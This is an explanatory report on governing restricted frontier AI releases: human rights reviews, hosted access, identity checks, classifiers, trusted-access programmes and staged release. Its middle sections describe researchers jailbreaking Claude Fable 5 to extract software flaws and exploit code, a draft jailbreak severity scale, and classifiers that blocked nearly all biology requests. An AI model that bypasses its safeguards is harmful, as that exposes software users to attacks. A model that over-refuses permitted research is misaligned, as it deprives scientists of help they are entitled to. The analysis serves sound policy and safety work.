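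The other reason, a practical one, is that reviewers of a new model usually know less about likelihood than about any other factor, and BSR concedes that calculating it can be impossible. BSR's method adds likelihood to severity to give what it calls salience. Adding likelihood helps reviewers choose between two harms of similar severity, but if they give it the same weight as severity, an optimistic guess about likelihood can push a grave harm down the list.

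Reviewers also have to establish how the company is involved in each harm, since that determines what it should do:

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Its model repeats a private person's medical details from the training data | Stop, and repair the harm |
| It contributes to the harm | It sells a hacking model, without conditions, to a police unit known for spying on journalists | Stop its own part, press the buyer to stop, and help with the repair |
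| Its product is directly linked to the harm | A carefully vetted customer secretly breaks its contract and hacks a rival | Use whatever influence it has over the customer |

A case can move from one category to another. If a developer learns what the customer in the last row is doing and keeps supplying the model, it may begin to contribute to the harm. A developer that plans an open-weight release has to act on the review's findings before it publishes the weights, because it will have almost no influence over users afterwards.

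### How to carry out a review

BSR says there is no single right way to do a human rights impact review, and describes seven steps that end with recommended actions. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should also provide remedy and report publicly on how they deal with harm. For an unreleased model, the work could go in this order.

1. Describe the system and its likely buyers. The description should include the results of capability and safeguard tests, the countries where the developer plans to sell the model, and the organisations that have already asked for it. A reviewer who sees only the marketing plan will miss the buyers the company would rather not discuss.

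2. Map the rights. For each right on the list, reviewers write down a specific way in which the release could affect it, and drop the right if they find none. They should also follow harms from one right to the next. BSR gives the example of a chatbot that exposes personal data, which someone then uses to find and attack the person.

3. Consult the people affected, or others who can speak for them. BSR looks for groups that face discrimination in law, in social custom or because of circumstances such as poverty and disability. It adds people who need to stay hidden and so may not speak up for their rights. For a surveillance tool these may be the most important people to hear from, and reviewers may have to reach them through lawyers or press freedom groups.

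4. Rank the impacts by severity, then use likelihood to order those of similar severity. Reviewers should also look for harms that build up. BSR's example is an image generator that produces a sexist stereotype, which does little damage once but can do a great deal over years of use.

5. Assign actions. Every serious finding should lead to a change in the terms of release, with a named person responsible and a deadline. If the company decides to change nothing, the record should give its reasons.

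6. Provide a way to complain and obtain remedy. It has to be open to people who are not customers. Several companies may share responsibility for one AI product, from data suppliers to the firm whose name is on the app. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) therefore recommends a single point of contact, which stops them from sending the complainant round in circles.

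7. Publish the ranking, the actions and any recommendations the company rejected. It can withhold details that would endanger the people consulted or help an attacker.

### BSR, HUDERIA and Article 27

BSR's method is one of several. Another is HUDERIA, from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council's committee on AI adopted HUDERIA as non-binding guidance on 28 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe’s Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA Methodology*. Article 27 of the EU AI Act makes a fundamental rights impact assessment compulsory for some organisations.

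| | BSR's method | HUDERIA | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Companies, by choice | Public bodies and companies, by choice | Mostly public bodies, by law |
| What it covers | All internationally recognised human rights | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Fundamental rights, in one organisation's use of a high-risk system |
| When | At any stage, including a decision to publish a model | Throughout a system's life | Before first use, with updates if the facts change |
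| What it produces | Ranked impacts and recommended actions | A plan to reduce the risks | A completed template that goes to a regulator |

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page divides the method into a general methodology and a more practical set of materials, called COBRA, for collecting information about a system's context, design and deployment. The method's main advantage for a release review is its attention to democracy and the rule of law. BSR acknowledges that human rights assessments concentrate on individuals and may not deal well with effects on society as a whole. A model that spreads many plausible lies during an election might do little measurable harm to any one voter, so reviewers who consider only individuals could underrate the harm.

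Article 27 of the AI Act applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, and not to developers who only supply one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must do an assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system, but not those for critical infrastructure. The same duty applies to organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for some kinds of insurance.

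The duty starts on 2 December 2027. Older guides give 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the date in amendments that took effect in July 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt unless someone significantly changes their design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft of the form that organisations will have to fill in (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Comments are open until 15 January 2027.

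Under Article 27 of the AI Act, a deployer must describe in its assessment how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they face. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong, including how anyone can complain. The article does not require the deployer to consult the people likely to be affected. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises the article for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The Act's list of breaches that carry large fines includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but not Article 27, so the penalty for skipping an assessment may depend on national rules.

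Deployers can reuse parts of the data protection assessments that many of them already have to write. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights campaigners, welcomes the survival of Article 27 but warns that this reuse could become a shortcut that narrows the rights assessment to data protection. The concern is reasonable because a benefits office could protect everyone's data and still refuse benefits to people who are entitled to them.

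EU-funded researchers get more help with ranking risks to rights than Article 27 gives deployers. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for these researchers that rates likelihood and severity for each right, on four levels each. It uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights. Not averaging is a good rule for any rights review, because an average would let several trivial findings hide one grave one.

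Of the three, BSR's method best suits a developer deciding whether to release a model, because it can cover a model or a publication decision before deployment. Reviewers can add HUDERIA's questions about democracy. Article 27 becomes useful later, when a public body wants to use the model for a particular purpose.

### Google's celebrity recognition service

Google offers a rare public example of a rights review that shaped a release. While developing a service that would let media companies identify celebrities in their footage, scene by scene, Google commissioned BSR to assess it, according to Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee in *Google's Human Rights by Design*.

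BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), a summary of the results, begins with the lack of an agreed definition of "celebrity". A loose definition could put children in the database, or adults who had not agreed to it. BSR also argued that famous people can be vulnerable, for example when their politics or sexuality makes them targets for harassment. The risks would increase if customers ran the service on news footage, amateur videos or closed-circuit television.

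BSR's recommendations led to four limits that Google said it intended to apply:

- The database would include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily being the subject of media attention.
- Celebrities could ask Google to remove them.
- Customers could use the service only on professionally filmed material that they owned or had adequate consent to use.
- Google would approve each customer, which had to work in entertainment, media or sport and declare a permitted use.

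When the service launched in October 2019, customers could not add people to the database and celebrities could opt out, 9to5Google reported. Google Cloud said BSR played an essential role in shaping the service and its policies. Doing the review before launch probably helped, because it is easier to leave children out of a database than to remove them after customers have built products on it.

The case provides weaker evidence about what happened after launch. BSR warned that Google had little insight into how customers would use the service, and recommended that Google talk to customers regularly to find misuse. BSR also left performance data to a separate review, although it recognised that such tools may identify people of some races more accurately than others. Google paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control.

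BSR raised two problems that Google could not solve alone. Rival companies might sell a similar service without Google's limits. Governments might also pressure media companies to use the service for censorship, for instance by blocking footage of politically active celebrities. Developers of restricted AI models face both problems on a larger scale.

Few human rights reviews of AI products have been published. In its February 2025 guide, BSR wrote that it and others had done many stand-alone assessments of AI for companies, but that none had been fully published. In a companion report that month, it said "few" had been and cited one by Microsoft on its business cloud and AI services. Neither the Google summary nor the Microsoft assessment covers a frontier general-purpose model. BSR's companion report is itself a full public assessment, but it covers the generative AI industry as a whole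 and draws partly on confidential reviews.

### A hypothetical review of a model that finds software flaws

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model that can find unknown flaws in common software and build working attacks on them. The developer plans to offer hosted access only to 40 companies and ten state agencies in several countries. The reviewers find three main risks and rank them by severity.

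| Rank and finding | Scale | Scope | Can anyone repair the harm? | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Surveillance of dissidents | Extreme: prison, torture or death | Perhaps thousands of people | Rarely | Depends on which agencies get access |
| 2. Unequal protection | Up to loss of life if a hospital's systems fail | Millions | Partly, if software makers issue fixes quickly | Almost certain to some degree |
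| 3. Loss of privacy during legitimate work | Moderate for most people | Millions | Not once the data have leaked | Fairly high without limits |

The reviewers ranked surveillance first because an agency could use the model to break into a dissident's phone, and the harm that may follow is irreversible. Unequal protection would have come first if they had ranked the risks by likelihood. The order of the other two risks was less clear. The reviewers put unequal protection ahead of privacy because a failed hospital system can kill people, whereas exposing most of the private information at stake would cause embarrassment or financial loss.

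Because of the first finding, the developer removes police and intelligence agencies from the access list and keeps only civilian agencies that defend public networks. Each agency must agree to test only systems that it runs or has permission to test, and the developer checks its own logs to see whether the agency's targets meet this condition. The developer should refuse the sale if an agency's government could order it to share access with the secret police, because a contract would offer little protection.

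In response to the second finding, the developer requires customers to report the flaws they find to whoever maintains the software, which protects people outside the programme too. It also reserves places for hospitals, small utilities and volunteers who maintain widely used free software, and sets a date for reconsidering wider access. The rights review shows that a short customer list also harms people, even though a security assessor would normally regard it as safer.

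Because of the third finding, customers must use copies of their systems without real personal data where possible, and the developer deletes session content after a short period. This deletion conflicts with the monitoring that the first finding requires. A workable compromise is to delete the messages and files the model came across, but keep the record of who used it and against which system for longer.

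The developer should also provide a complaint channel for anyone who suspects that a customer has used the model against them. A dissident whose phone was hacked is unlikely to know which tool the attacker used, so the complaint need not prove that the model was involved. The developer can compare the time and target of the attack with its own records.

The developer cannot rely on a later assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act to cover these findings. Article 27 would not apply to most private security companies, looking for software flaws is not in itself one of the high-risk uses that require an assessment, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security.

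### Objections to rights reviews

A developer can assess a dangerous capability together with a list of likely buyers, as in the hypothetical case, without predicting everything people might do with a general-purpose model. A restricted release makes this easier because the developer chooses the buyers. Developers can still object that a general-purpose model has too many uses to assess, and BSR partly agrees. It says that a model's uses are probably still undecided during development, which makes it hard to design precise protections, and that removing every risk at that stage may be neither possible nor appropriate. Organisations that later adopt the model can assess their own uses. Article 27 lets them rely on a developer's existing assessment in similar cases, but they should do so sparingly, since a developer in California knows little about how a Polish benefits office works.

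Consultation takes time, and a developer may not want to tell outsiders about an unreleased model. The delay is harmful when the model could help defenders repair flaws before attackers find them. But most of the work can begin early. Reviewers can ask press freedom groups about AI hacking tools generally, months before a particular model exists, and BSR encourages companies to reuse what they learned from earlier consultations. If there still isn't time to finish consulting before release, the developer can first give access to a few customers whose use raises little concern, then finish consulting before giving access to any state agency.

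The objection that companies assess themselves is stronger. Article 27 requires a self-assessment with no compulsory outside check, as Agenda Digitale's *AI Act, perché la Fria diventa centrale per i diritti fondamentali* points out. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many organisations developing, selling or using AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. Hiring a consultancy provides expertise but only partial independence. BSR's members, for example, include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and the companies it assesses may be its future clients.

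A reviewer needs at least editorial control, as BSR had in the Google case. Publishing the review would do more, because people who were consulted could say whether the company had ignored them. A public authority could go further. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026) report in *AI & Human Rights* that in September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a statutory body that could test AI systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. They doubt that one regulator would know enough about every industry. That is less of a problem for frontier models, which come from a handful of companies and raise many of the same questions wherever people use them.

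Rights language can also seem a poor fit for catastrophic risk. Calling a pandemic a violation of the right to life is accurate but adds little, and asking whose rights are at stake is less useful when everyone is in danger. BSR acknowledges that its method is mainly qualitative and cannot replace technical tests. A rights reviewer can't estimate how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and should get that evidence from the capability testers.

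The method of ranking harms by severity suits catastrophes better than the language of human rights does. A deadly pandemic is about as severe as a harm can be in scale, scope and remediability, so a reviewer who puts severity first will not dismiss it for being unlikely. Reviewers can also look at how unevenly the harm would fall. People in countries with weak health systems would probably wait longest for vaccines, so developers have a reason to include those countries' health agencies when deciding who gets early access to a model for defensive research.

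## Access controls: who may use a model and for what

A human rights review might recommend denying a police unit access to a hacking model but offering access to a hospital. The developer can follow both recommendations only through hosted access, because it cannot control who uses the model once it publishes the weights.

### Hosted access and open weights

*Structured Access* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane, describes an alternative to publishing a model's weights. The developer uses technical means, such as filters, and often bureaucratic ones, such as application forms, to control how people interact with the model. Users get the model's answers but can't copy the model, and they can modify it only in ways the developer allows. Shevlane wanted to keep safe uses widely available while preventing dangerous ones. A developer can't do this by publishing the weights,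 because everyone downloads the same file.

In February 2023 Meta tried a compromise, giving the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied and accepted a licence for non-commercial research. The Verge reported that someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan about a week later for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already running the model on their own computers.

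A licence binds only the people who accept it. Those who got LLaMA through 4chan had not accepted its licence, and Meta had no technical way to stop them from using the model. No catastrophe followed, but LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so the leak is poor evidence of what would happen if the weights of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra leaked.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first test what a hostile user could do with them. OpenAI did this before it published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) describe how they fine-tuned gpt-oss (trained the finished model further) to make it as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to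 solve security puzzles by writing and running code.

The modified model still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had placed below its High threshold in both areas. It was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. This is the right kind of test for an open-weight release, since any user can remove the model's refusals. But people can keep improving gpt-oss with better data and tools than OpenAI had in 2025.

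The strongest current models would fail such a test: with its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's Zero Energy range every time.

Supporters of open weights have good arguments. Open weights let outside researchers examine a model's inner workings, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later, and publish the result without the developer's permission. With a hosted model, researchers depend on the developer to supply a version without safeguards and keep it running.

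Open weights also help competition, because the developer of a hosted model can restrict uses that threaten its business. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately weakened the model's help with building highly capable AI and did not notify users, according to *Behold Mythos!* in the newsletter The Batch. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called the secrecy "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the model to refuse such requests openly or pass them to a weaker one. The newsletter's editors still objected, and compared the rule to Microsoft forbidding people to write rival programs on Windows. The comparison is incomplete, because Anthropic treats automated AI research as a possible route to catastrophe and Microsoft has no such concern about rival software. But Anthropic competes with some of the people it restricts, which gives them reason to doubt its motives.

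The third argument is independence from a few firms. An organisation that holds a model's weights can keep using the model if the developer raises its prices, goes bankrupt or receives an order from its government. Fable 5's customers lacked this protection when they lost access three days after the launch.

These benefits make a strong case for publishing models that add little danger. If a model has a dangerous capability, hosted access can provide some of the benefits, though users will still depend on the developer. For example, the developer can let researchers study an unprotected version on its own computers and promise to keep old versions running.

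### From identity checks to regional limits

Identity checks are the most basic control on a hosted model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives security professionals access to models with fewer cyber safeguards. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. Security firms that want to practise attacks must also show that they do this for a living, for instance with an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software flaw. Anthropic says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

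An identity check establishes who applied, but somebody else may later steal the account, so Anthropic also sets security rules for its customers. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier of the programme requires a phishing-resistant login method.

Developers also limit verified users to approved purposes. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and physical damage in every tier. By default, customers may use the programme only for their own organisation's security work, and a firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval. Whether a request is lawful can depend on whether the target's owner has agreed to it, which a model can't determine from the request. Anthropic asks in-house teams that practise attacks to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

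Contracts make such limits legally binding. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover third-party claims if someone uses its access in breach of those terms. The form also includes questions about checks on insiders and the named person who will oversee access. OpenAI can end access without a refund. These terms give a university or drug company a strong reason to watch its own staff, whom OpenAI can't observe, but they won't deter a terrorist.

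Developers retain data because some attacks show up only across many requests, each of which looks harmless. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. It promised not to train on the data and to log all human access to it. The rule overrode earlier contracts under which Anthropic kept no data, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

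Customers with confidential data objected, and Anthropic developed a system that stores the records on computers the customer controls. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the customer also does any human review by default. This is better for a hospital's patients, but it makes a dishonest customer harder to catch, because that customer would be reviewing its own conduct. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on automated monitoring. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the models with no retention.

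A cap on users reduces the number of people who could misuse an account or lose control of it. Anthropic allows up to 75 users per organisation in its middle tier and 25 in its highest. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it removes the extra users. But a cap on users doesn't limit what each one can do, and a single account could do a lot of damage with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer worried about that would also have to cap each account's activity.

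Regional limits are the least precise of these controls. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only US organisations could use it. The October rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* allow it to turn an organisation down because of the local legal environment or the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access, among other reasons. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A human rights reviewer would welcome both rules. But location is a poor guide to intentions, so regional limits may exclude a hospital in an authoritarian country and still admit a criminal in an approved country who submits a convincing application.

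### Missed requests and false alarms

Classifiers check each request, so they can catch an approved user who asks for something dangerous. But they also miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. With a given classifier, a developer can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

Because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest will miss one dangerous request and block almost 10,000 harmless ones. If the developer makes the classifier strict enough to catch the missed request, and it then wrongly blocks 5 per cent of harmless requests, it will block about 40,000 more of them. That might be worthwhile if the missed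 request could help start a pandemic, but not if it could only help someone deface a website.

In its description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. Writing ransomware is an example.
- High-risk dual uses are part of a security professional's job but also of a criminal's, such as building a working attack on a software flaw.
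- Low-risk dual uses mostly help defenders, such as finding flaws that other widely available tools can find.
- Benign uses include fixing a known flaw and studying an attack after it has happened.

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two groups completely. They also block much of the third, and some of the fourth by mistake, because Anthropic set them to block some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin. This margin is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

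Fable 5 passes most blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and notifies the user, so a false alarm is less disruptive than an outright refusal would be. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. They affected some users more than others, because security researchers and biologists may ask about little besides computer or biological viruses, which most people never ask about.

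The restrictions on Fable 5 affected biologists most. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, but argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its own tests. Users could then get help with lab results and homework, but requests about professional research on viruses, toxins and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

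Widening access in those fields is hard because useful and harmful work can involve the same steps. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Even a classifier that interpreted every request correctly could not always distinguish a drug developer from a poisoner, so the model's developer also needs to know who is asking.

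### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic combined classifiers with checks on users when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, whose classifiers covered hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation. Mythos 5 had the cyber safeguards lifted and went to the Project Glasswing partners that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

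Earlier that month, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. On 9 June it announced that its safeguards were ready. Testing may have finished in the meantime, but the company also had commercial reasons to move quickly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that it had filed confidential papers for a share sale just over a week before the launch.

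The evidence for the safeguards was good but incomplete. Testers in Anthropic's outside bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But AISI's skilled team had made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests, which suggests that a longer attempt might succeed. Anthropic itself thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks.

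On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees, and the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

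The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to CyberScoop, another researcher also claimed a jailbreak, and the administration reasoned that foreign adversaries could do what Americans had done within days.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, although the order banned only some users. Checking where people lived would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. The government could enforce a sudden change of policy only because the models were hosted.

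According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then tested other models and found that less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same attack demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

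Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned worldwide on 1 July.

Nearly every technical detail of this account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". CyberScoop found some outside support from security experts, who disputed that anyone had used the bypass to reach dangerous new abilities. If Anthropic's comparison is correct, the order did little for security, because foreigners could still get the same help from Opus 4.8.

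The 99 per cent figure applies to one known technique and does not show how well the classifier would perform against a new one. For most users, the episode immediately meant more interruptions to legitimate work.

Anthropic later reversed part of that result. In September it began letting all users of Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though not build attacks on them, and estimated that the cyber safeguards would interrupt users of its coding tool about 60 per cent less often. Within three months, Anthropic was offering the public much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get. Either the June order was an overreaction, or the access considered acceptable had changed as similar abilities spread to other models. The government and the company had no agreed measure for deciding which.

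### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic is developing a measure of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to give a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the final level if the formula misses something, but they can't lower it.

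The draft can be applied to the Amazon case as follows.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets expert-level help that existing tools don't offer | Zero, if weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | Probably low: it revealed several flaws, but Anthropic describes only one kind of behaviour |
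| Ease of weaponisation | A user with little skill at prompting can quickly produce a working attack | Uncertain: Anthropic's account gives no number of attempts |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Uncertain: researchers found it within days, but they were specialists |

Under the draft, if the first row, capability gain, is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, the lowest possible rating. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique that led the government to cut off every foreign user would have received that rating.

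The result depends on Anthropic's comparison, which showed that other models could reproduce what the Amazon researchers had obtained. An assessor should also try the technique on harder targets, because a bypass that reveals an easy flaw might later reveal one that only Fable 5 can find. If it did, the capability gain would no longer be zero and the other three rows would count.

Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but one that lets a model find it now scores zero because every scanner can detect it. This is a sensible way to measure marginal risk, but if all models became more dangerous together, developers could rate one jailbreak after another as harmless.

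A company threatened with an order shouldn't do the scoring alone. CAISI or AISI could keep a set of test targets and run the comparison itself. In June that might have taken a few days, and the government would have known before acting whether Opus 4.8 could do the same thing.

### Trusted access for security and biology

OpenAI initially took a more open approach than Anthropic. On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic confined Mythos Preview to selected partners, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company preferred objective checks that it could increasingly automate. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version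 trained to refuse less security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's approach, though both companies were responding to similar risks.

By December the two companies' programmes looked much more alike. OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak.

| Programme and tier | Who can apply | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Help with investigating attacks, analysing malware and confirming flaws |
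| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Help with authorised break-ins and building attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids, reviewed with the US government | Help with the highest-risk authorised tests |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, but normally not the Astra models |
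| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the Astra models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | A specialist hacking model, after OpenAI verifies their security setup |

Anthropic is now more permissive toward individuals in one respect. It includes Mythos 5.2 in all three tiers, so an approved individual can use its strongest model with some cyber safeguards loosened, whereas an individual with Daybreak Blue normally gets GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard safeguards. The comparison is rough because Anthropic keeps more restrictions in its lowest tier than in the others.

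Even after OpenAI grants approval, the ordinary refusals stay on unless an administrator gives particular employees or projects access. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must then also turn on the permissive setting for each request. These steps help prevent employees from using the permissive version by accident, and they limit the exposure if someone steals an ordinary account.

Biology programmes rely more on institutions because nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone a virus might infect, whereas a security tester can prove that a network's owner agreed to a test. OpenAI therefore asks whether the research fits the mission of the applicant's institution. It limited the life sciences model it launched in April to selected business customers that work on human health and have strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).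 Vetted developers and government partners can use OpenAI's models to build defences against biological threats, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Approved scientists get a Mythos model with safeguards designed for professional research, while the safeguards in other areas stay on. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the program alongside the cyber programme as a way for vetted organisations to get its latest Mythos model. Keeping the two permissions separate is sensible, since organisations approved for one kind of work, such as vaccine research, don't need the model's help with the other, such as hacking.

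### Who gets in, and who decides

Trusted access gives approved firms an advantage over everyone else. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said that when only 200 organisations have a capability, "it barely moves the needle for the industry" (Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*). Early members also keep part of their lead, since Anthropic's October rules moved Glasswing partners into the most powerful tier without new approval for current models, while newcomers faced a detailed review.

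Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes plans to reach smaller defenders by building the model into security tools they already use, along with $35 million in credits for groups that repair open-source software. This is a good approach for a small hospital, which needs repaired software more than it needs a hacking model. It does less for a small security company, which must still buy the capability from a larger competitor or apply for access itself. Small testing firms can apply separately for Red Team Access if they have at least two certified testers, have been registered for a year and can show recent work.

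In biology, small institutions have fewer options. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, so a university laboratory without one won't be considered, even if its intentions are good.

Poorer countries have had the least access. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 200 organisations in June, the Financial Times reported that the countries included Australia, Japan, India and much of western Europe, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*. None of those named was in Africa or Latin America. People there still benefit if a partner finds and repairs a flaw in software used worldwide, but this doesn't protect a local bank's own systems, which attackers may find easier to break into.

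Developers could reserve places for national cyber defence teams in these countries, provided the teams are separate from the police and intelligence services. This would cost a developer far less than opening a model to everyone, and there would be few enough applicants to check properly.

Some people object to the government choosing who may use a model. TechCentral reported that in June OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and gave the model to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with officials. Sam Altman accepted the need for safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." An executive order signed that month had set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models. OpenAI warned that this degree of oversight should not become permanent.

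Altman's complaint is fair, because officials who chose a restricted model's customers could favour political allies or punish a company's foreign customers. But if the government doesn't choose them, the company does. OpenAI reserves the right to end access to its biology programme "in its sole discretion". Anthropic can narrow or withdraw cyber access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies, and applicants it rejects can reapply to it after seven days.

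Both companies now publish criteria for access, which helps. A fairer system would also give applicants written reasons and let them appeal to an outside body. A government that wanted a customer removed would have to give its reasons to the same body, in secret if necessary. Urgent suspensions could take effect immediately and be reviewed within days. This process would slow some decisions, but without it in June, the letter gave no details and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

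Vetting can also fail. An honest applicant may later hire a dishonest employee, and one of the people who gained access to Mythos Preview through a supplier already had legitimate access to Anthropic's models through their job. Boehm would prefer to let everyone use the capability, which would avoid the problem of choosing users but would also give attackers the same tool. Developers do better to assume that some approved users will prove untrustworthy, and to limit what those users can do before anyone notices.

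That is the reason to combine identity checks with monitoring, user limits and bans on the worst activities, even in the highest tier. It is harder to tell how well the combination works, because undetected misuse looks the same as no misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI could make this easier to judge by publishing how many approved accounts they have suspended, how they discovered the misuse, and how long it had gone on.

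## Staged release: how it works and how it has gone

Access controls limit who may use a model at a given time. In a staged release, the developer also plans how to loosen those limits, and uses the results of each step to decide whether to take the next. Honest users have to wait, so the delay needs to produce either information about the model or repairs to whatever it could damage.

### The parts of a staged release

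Before starting a real staged release, a developer sets out the steps and a question to answer at each one, such as whether software makers can repair flaws as fast as the model finds them. It also chooses the measure it will use to decide whether to take the next step, and sets a date for that decision.

A staged release needs a measure for judging results, because without one the developer can treat almost any result as permission to continue. It also needs a date for deciding whether to widen access. Otherwise, the company can keep a temporary limit for as long as it likes, and hospitals and banks can't plan for when attackers will have the model too. The date shouldn't commit the developer to widening access whatever the results.

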